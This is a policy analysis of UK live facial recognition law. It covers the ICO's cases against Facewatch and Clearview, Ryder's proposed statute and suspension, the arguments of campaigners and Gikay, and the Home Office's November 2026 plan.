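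The Facewatch case is the best test of enforcement against a retail system. In February 2022 the ICO told the company that it had breached the rules on fairness, purpose, storage, special category data and criminal offence data, among others. It had failed to balance its own and its clients' interests against people's rights. Facewatch made changes in response, and on 28 March 2023 the ICO (2023) closed the case without taking regulatory action. Bonner (2023), then a deputy commissioner, said the company had begun to focus on repeat and serious offenders, appointed a data protection officer, and taken steps to keep vulnerable people off its watchlist. The published copy of the closing letter omits most details of these changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether the changes dealt with every breach.

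Bonner wrote that the decision was "not a blanket approval" of Facewatch or of LFR. Facewatch nevertheless advertised that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. The ICO told the company to stop making this misleading claim, because the investigation had covered only certain aspects of its work. Big Brother Watch criticised the regulator's approach as permissive.

The Facewatch case shows that the law covers private watchlists and that the ICO can make a company change its practices without a fine. But mistakes have still been reported since. SmarterArticles reports that in April 2025 staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long he was barred for stealing £75 of goods on an earlier visit, when he had in fact paid for a packet of cat treats. Staff at a London branch of Sainsbury's ejected Warren Rajah after the system had flagged someone else. Facewatch blamed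 human error in both cases. If that is right, better face-matching software would not have helped either man. Data protection law already requires accurate records, so Long's case points to poor practice or weak enforcement more than to a missing rule. The ICO had said in its closing letter that it would revisit the matter if anyone reported further incidents.

Enforcement against a foreign company can take much longer. The American firm Clearview AI copied more than three billion images from websites, including Facebook and YouTube, to build a search engine for faces. BuzzFeed News reported that the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency were among the British organisations that had used it. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed,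 and the First-tier Tribunal ruled that its activities fell outside the data protection rules.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling. It held that the ICO did have jurisdiction and sent the case back to the lower tribunal, according to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It did not decide whether the fine should stand. Clearview then got permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International opposed any exemption for companies that serve foreign police forces. When the hearing began, more than four years after the fine, the dispute was still about whether British data protection law applied to Clearview.

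In a May 2025 legal analysis, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that biometric surveillance had "no specific legal basis" in either the public or the private sector, according to *Biometric Technologies*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the Institute wanted a single legal framework for police use, private surveillance and systems that infer emotions. Because the Institute also commissioned the Ryder Review, its agreement with Ryder is not independent confirmation.

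The Institute's phrase is accurate in that Parliament has passed no Act specifically for these technologies, but a company can process data lawfully without one. The Institute also thought that police guidance met only some of the requirements in *Bridges*, but the High Court has since found the Metropolitan Police's policy clear enough. The Institute's argument is stronger outside policing. A shop does not have to publish the kind of detailed policy that the High Court accepted. After Big Brother Watch complained about an LFR trial at Asda in 2025, barristers at 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* pointed out that private use had not faced the same legal scrutiny as police use.

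## Whether to suspend, ban or regulate live facial recognition

Ryder wanted Parliament to pass a new statute on biometrics, and everyone to stop using live facial recognition (LFR) until it did. Liberty and Big Brother Watch told him they wanted a total ban. Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, thinks police should keep using LFR while the rules improve. In November 2026 the government promised a statute but no suspension.

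### How Ryder's system would work

Ryder wanted the statute to be technologically neutral, so that it would still apply as new kinds of biometrics appeared. It would set procedures and principles for four stages: testing, piloting, use and evaluation. Before testing, piloting or using a biometric technology on the public, an organisation would have to:

1. assess the effect on equality and publish the assessment;
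2. assess the effect on the privacy of individuals and groups, and publish that too;
3. assess the accuracy of the particular software it planned to use;
4. analyse whether the use was necessary and proportionate, including whether something less intrusive would work;
5. refer the plan to a national Biometrics Ethics Board, if it was a public body.

The accuracy check has to come early because LFR systems delete the faces that do not match. This protects privacy, but nobody can check later whether the software worked worse for some groups.

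Organisations would also have to get authorisation from a statutory body, or at least consult one, before using a new technology or using an existing one in a new way. Suppose a police force that had only used LFR from vans wanted to fix cameras to lampposts. It would publish its assessments, consult the regulator and the ethics board, and then follow a binding code of practice on LFR. If it broke the code, the regulator could issue a compliance notice, as in Scotland, and someone could challenge the force in court. The force would still have its duties under human rights, equality and data protection law, which Ryder considered necessary but insufficient.

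The ethics board would include experts in ethics, human rights and technology, and perhaps retired chief constables, but nobody with a stake in operational decisions. Some police witnesses wanted forces to choose what to refer to it, saying they would always want important issues scrutinised. Ryder replied that in that case compulsory referral would do them no harm. The board could not veto a plan, but it would publish its advice, and a public body that rejected the advice would have to publish its reasons within 14 days and before going ahead.

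This is a reasonable compromise for a new technology or policy, but Ryder wanted public bodies to refer "every proposed use", with few exceptions. The Metropolitan Police recorded ten LFR deployments in roughly the first two weeks of 2026, according to Liberty's response to the Home Office consultation that February. A board that had to advise on each one would either delay the police or start approving plans routinely. It would do more good if forces referred only their policies and any new kinds of use.

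Ryder would accept either a separate regulator or a specialist commissioner inside the ICO, but he wanted a prominent, named commissioner with enough money and technical staff to monitor systems continuously and check them for bias.

Ryder gives much more detail on what organisations must assess than on what they may do. He does not specify which offences justify LFR or how many people a watchlist may include, and leaves such limits to the codes. Much of the disagreement since then has been about those limits.

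### Ryder's case for a suspension

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had already said that police should not use facial recognition beyond existing pilots until they had resolved concerns about bias and effectiveness. Ryder wanted the pilots to stop too. He pointed out that the deployments in *Bridges* were officially pilots and still violated people's rights. Big Brother Watch (2026) adds that police tend to keep what they have piloted, and gives the fixed cameras in Croydon as an example. Ryder was right not to exempt pilots, because a pilot on a public street affects the people it scans in the same way as any other deployment.

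The rest of his argument is weaker. He relied on the number and variety of organisations calling for a ban, and on the ruling in *Bridges*. But their number and variety do not show that they are right, and *Bridges* concerned one force's rules. He also wanted companies to suspend LFR, although he had gathered little evidence about them. As precedents he cited Amazon, which stopped police from using its facial recognition software for a year in 2020, and Microsoft, which refused to sell its own to American police until Congress passed a law. Both companies were restricting their own products, which is much easier than stopping the use of everyone else's.

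A better argument for a suspension is that a technology is harder to restrict once police forces have bought the equipment and built their work around it. Big Brother Watch reports a widespread fear that the expansion of LFR is already a "fait accompli", whatever the public thinks. The government announced the largest expansion of LFR so far while it was consulting on a new law. The history of the DNA database also supports this argument.

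Ryder set no time limit on the suspension he recommended. If the government had accepted it in June 2022, it would still have been in force in December 2026, and ministers could have prolonged it by failing to legislate.

### The case for a ban

Big Brother Watch argues that people should not have to identify themselves to the police unless officers suspect them of something. Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past, so the group considers it a mass identity check that can never be proportionate. Better software would not remove this objection. Liberty told Ryder that fixing the errors would only lead to "the perfection of surveillance technology".

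This argument does not depend on whether the rules are clear, so the 2026 judgment for the Metropolitan Police does not refute it. But the comparison with an identity check is inexact, because LFR normally identifies only people on the watchlist. It would be closer if police installed permanent cameras across a city and searched for many more people.

Big Brother Watch still wants the new law to prohibit LFR explicitly, with the EU's AI Act as the minimum. Liberty has moved further from its earlier position. It regrets that the consultation did not ask whether police should use the technology at all, but it now supports the EU approach, which bans LFR as a starting point and then allows exceptions. Under the Act, police may use LFR in public places only when strictly necessary to:

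- search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack;
- find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Liberty would require a judge or an independent authority to approve the use of live facial recognition (LFR) in advance. In an emergency the police could start first, but they would have to apply within 24 hours and stop if refused. Liberty would also ban LFR at protests, citing a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel in which 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would avoid events where they knew police were using it.

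Liberty's main legal argument is that LFR can be useful without being necessary. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that LFR needs the highest level of justification. Liberty doubts that London's watchlists meet that standard. Every Metropolitan Police deployment in 2025 used a list of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, and list sizes barely differed between parts of London. These figures suggest that the force searches for much the same broad group wherever it goes, rather than for people it expects to find in a particular place. They do not prove that it reuses its lists, because lists of similar length could contain different people.

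Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues, much as Liberty does, for prohibiting most uses and restricting the rest to very specific circumstances. Although campaigners still talk about bans, much of the practical dispute is now about how serious a crime must be to justify a search and who should approve it.

### Gikay's case for gradual reform

In the Cambridge Law Journal article *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay (2023) argued that existing law had no gaps that called for comprehensive reform. He took *Bridges* as evidence that equality law works, because the Court of Appeal used it to hold South Wales Police to a demanding standard. People can also seek compensation under the Human Rights Act, or sue for negligence if officers wrongly detain them after a false match. He conceded that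 some other claims would be difficult. For example, a claim for misuse of private information would probably fail if the police scanned someone's face but never disclosed the scan to anyone.

Gikay wanted to adjust the law step by step, as evidence of actual harm emerged. He cited American regulators, who have applied decades-old credit laws to automated lending decisions. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the company Conduent $1.1 million after its automated reports put errors in the credit files of more than a million people.

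For LFR, he proposed national rules on watchlists and limits on where, when and in what circumstances police could use it. Ministers could make these rules through secondary legislation, which does not require a new Act, or forces could put them in local policies. As an alternative, he suggested that police could use LFR openly only to deter crime and protect public safety, and investigate mainly through covert surveillance, with a judge's approval except in urgent cases. The judge's approval would add an independent check that open deployments lack, but people unaware of the cameras could not avoid them or easily complain.

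The High Court's ruling on the Metropolitan Police policy supports Gikay's view that rules can be clear enough without being set out in a statute. His use of *Bridges* is less convincing, since the equality duty worked only because a member of the public went to court. Waiting for evidence of harm also means some people have to suffer it first. The credit example depended on a specialist regulator with the power to fine, and Britain has no such regulator for biometrics.

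Gikay has since changed his position on legislation. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) supports an Act of Parliament with general rules and an independent oversight body, and would leave the details to secondary legislation and codes. This is close to Ryder's structure, yet Gikay wrongly cites Ryder as an example of someone proposing "blanket prohibition". Ryder expressly declined to support a permanent ban, because he could not rule out that police could use LFR lawfully under a proper framework. Gikay lists Big Brother Watch's 2020 briefing under moratoriums, although the group told Ryder it wanted a total ban.

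He argues that bans and moratoriums prevent police from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs, and that a suspension would have lost the Metropolitan Police years of experience, including a year with more than 900 arrests. A suspension would have stopped trials in real conditions, but Ryder's proposed statute provides for pilots, so trials could have resumed under legal safeguards once Parliament acted. Laboratory tests with volunteers could presumably have continued, since Ryder's summary refers only to LFR "in public". However, those tests could not show how well LFR works on a busy street.

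Gikay also wants to stop police from using LFR solely for minor offences. He cites a Home Office survey in which 87% of people accepted LFR for sexual violence, but only 56% for antisocial behaviour. Under his proposal, police could still include minor offenders on a watchlist if the main purpose was to find serious ones. With lists of around 15,000 people, police could nearly always claim that purpose, so the rule would achieve little unless someone outside the force checked. Gikay would require independent approval only in exceptional cases, whereas Liberty wants it for every use of LFR.

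### What the Croydon arrests show

The Home Office argues for continued use mainly by citing results. It says fixed LFR cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including of people wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Metropolitan Police reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching orders or notification requirements.

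The arrests show that the cameras find wanted people, including some wanted for very serious crimes. If LFR had been suspended, at least some of the 173 would probably have stayed free for longer. Ryder did not take this into account when he made his recommendation, but he had less reason to, since LFR was producing few arrests at the time. Gikay counts about nine arrests from nine Metropolitan Police deployments between February 2020 and July 2022.

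But the total does not show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway, or how many the courts later convicted. The Home Office also does not say how many of the 173 were wanted for minor offences, or how many faces the cameras scanned to find them. The fall in crime is even harder to interpret, because it covers one area, the announcement gives no comparison with similar places without cameras, and crime can fall for many other reasons. The carnival figures also show that police use LFR to check on people who are not necessarily wanted for anything, since they arrested only seven of the 86 for a breach.

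Better figures would help a court or Parliament decide whether live facial recognition is proportionate. But Ryder called for a suspension because the rules did not give enough protection, and better figures would not show whether they do. A power can help police catch many criminals and still need tighter limits, as the DNA database did.

### The government's plan

Between 4 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, the Home Office asked for views on changing the law. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, it said that LFR already had an "established legal basis" but that people needed clearer rules. The Home Office was therefore offering to improve the law, but did not accept Ryder's view that police could not use LFR lawfully in the meantime. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), it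 received 1,261 responses online and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. Liberty welcomed the commitment to a dedicated legal framework in the King's Speech.

The Home Office published its plan on 4 November 2026. It adopts Ryder's basic structure but leaves out the suspension and much of the scrutiny he wanted before deployment.

| Ryder's recommendation | What the government has announced | Result |
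|---|---|---|
| Technologically neutral statute (1) | A statute on biometrics and similar technologies for police and other public bodies | Largely matched, but companies get a separate code |
| Five duties and prior authorisation or consultation (1) | Independent testing for bias; police use must be proportionate and based on intelligence | Partly matched; no general system of prior authorisation announced |
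| Binding codes with compliance notices (3) | A code that all police forces must follow, with court injunctions in extreme cases | Largely matched; other enforcement powers undecided |
| Binding LFR code for police and private users (4) | The police code, and a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime | Partly matched; enforcement against businesses undecided |
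| Suspension of LFR (5) | Funding to triple the number of LFR vans | Rejected |
| Existing legal duties kept (6) | A clearer set of laws in place of the current "patchwork" | Relationship with existing duties unclear |
| National ethics board with published advice (7 and 8) | No ethics board in the announcement; the new watchdog will advise ministers on emerging technologies | Missing |
| Single, specialist, properly resourced oversight (9) | A new independent body that takes over and expands existing oversight roles | Matched in structure; resources undecided |

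The government was right to include public bodies other than the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had asked it to cover local authorities, the tax authority and the benefits department, while Gikay wanted the law to apply only to law enforcement authorities. A law that covered only the police could miss the organisation that owned the cameras, as Liberty's example of Hammersmith and Fulham shows. The council plans to spend £3.2 million on surveillance, including LFR cameras, and says the scheme "cannot and does not operate without a police support team".

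The business code is narrower than Ryder wanted. It would cover shops looking for thieves, but apparently not employers monitoring staff or companies using LFR for marketing.

The proposed limit on police deployments could also be weak. The Home Office says officers will be able to use LFR only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal suggested requiring reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there. In a large city, a wanted person could be almost anywhere, so the limit's strength will depend heavily on the bill's exact wording.

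William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had watched recent deployments and seen differences between forces, which he thought national standards could reduce. But he listed seven questions that the government had not answered:

1. Which oversight arrangements will be in the Act, and which only in the code?
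2. How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
3. Who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable?
4. What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
5. How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
6. How will anyone enforce the rules against businesses?
7. Will the new body have enough resources?

Ryder's question about who decides is probably the most important. He proposed combining advance consultation, a public ethics process and a final decision by the police. Liberty would give the decision to a judge or another independent authority. The government has described a watchdog that can act when forces break the rules, but has not said whether anyone outside the police must agree before forces start using the technology. If the watchdog can only step in afterwards, the law will keep one of the main weaknesses Ryder identified.

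The government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to put the bill before Parliament, and they did not appear to have done so by early December. Meanwhile, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology on 25 November, including what governance would keep its use proportionate. The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February.
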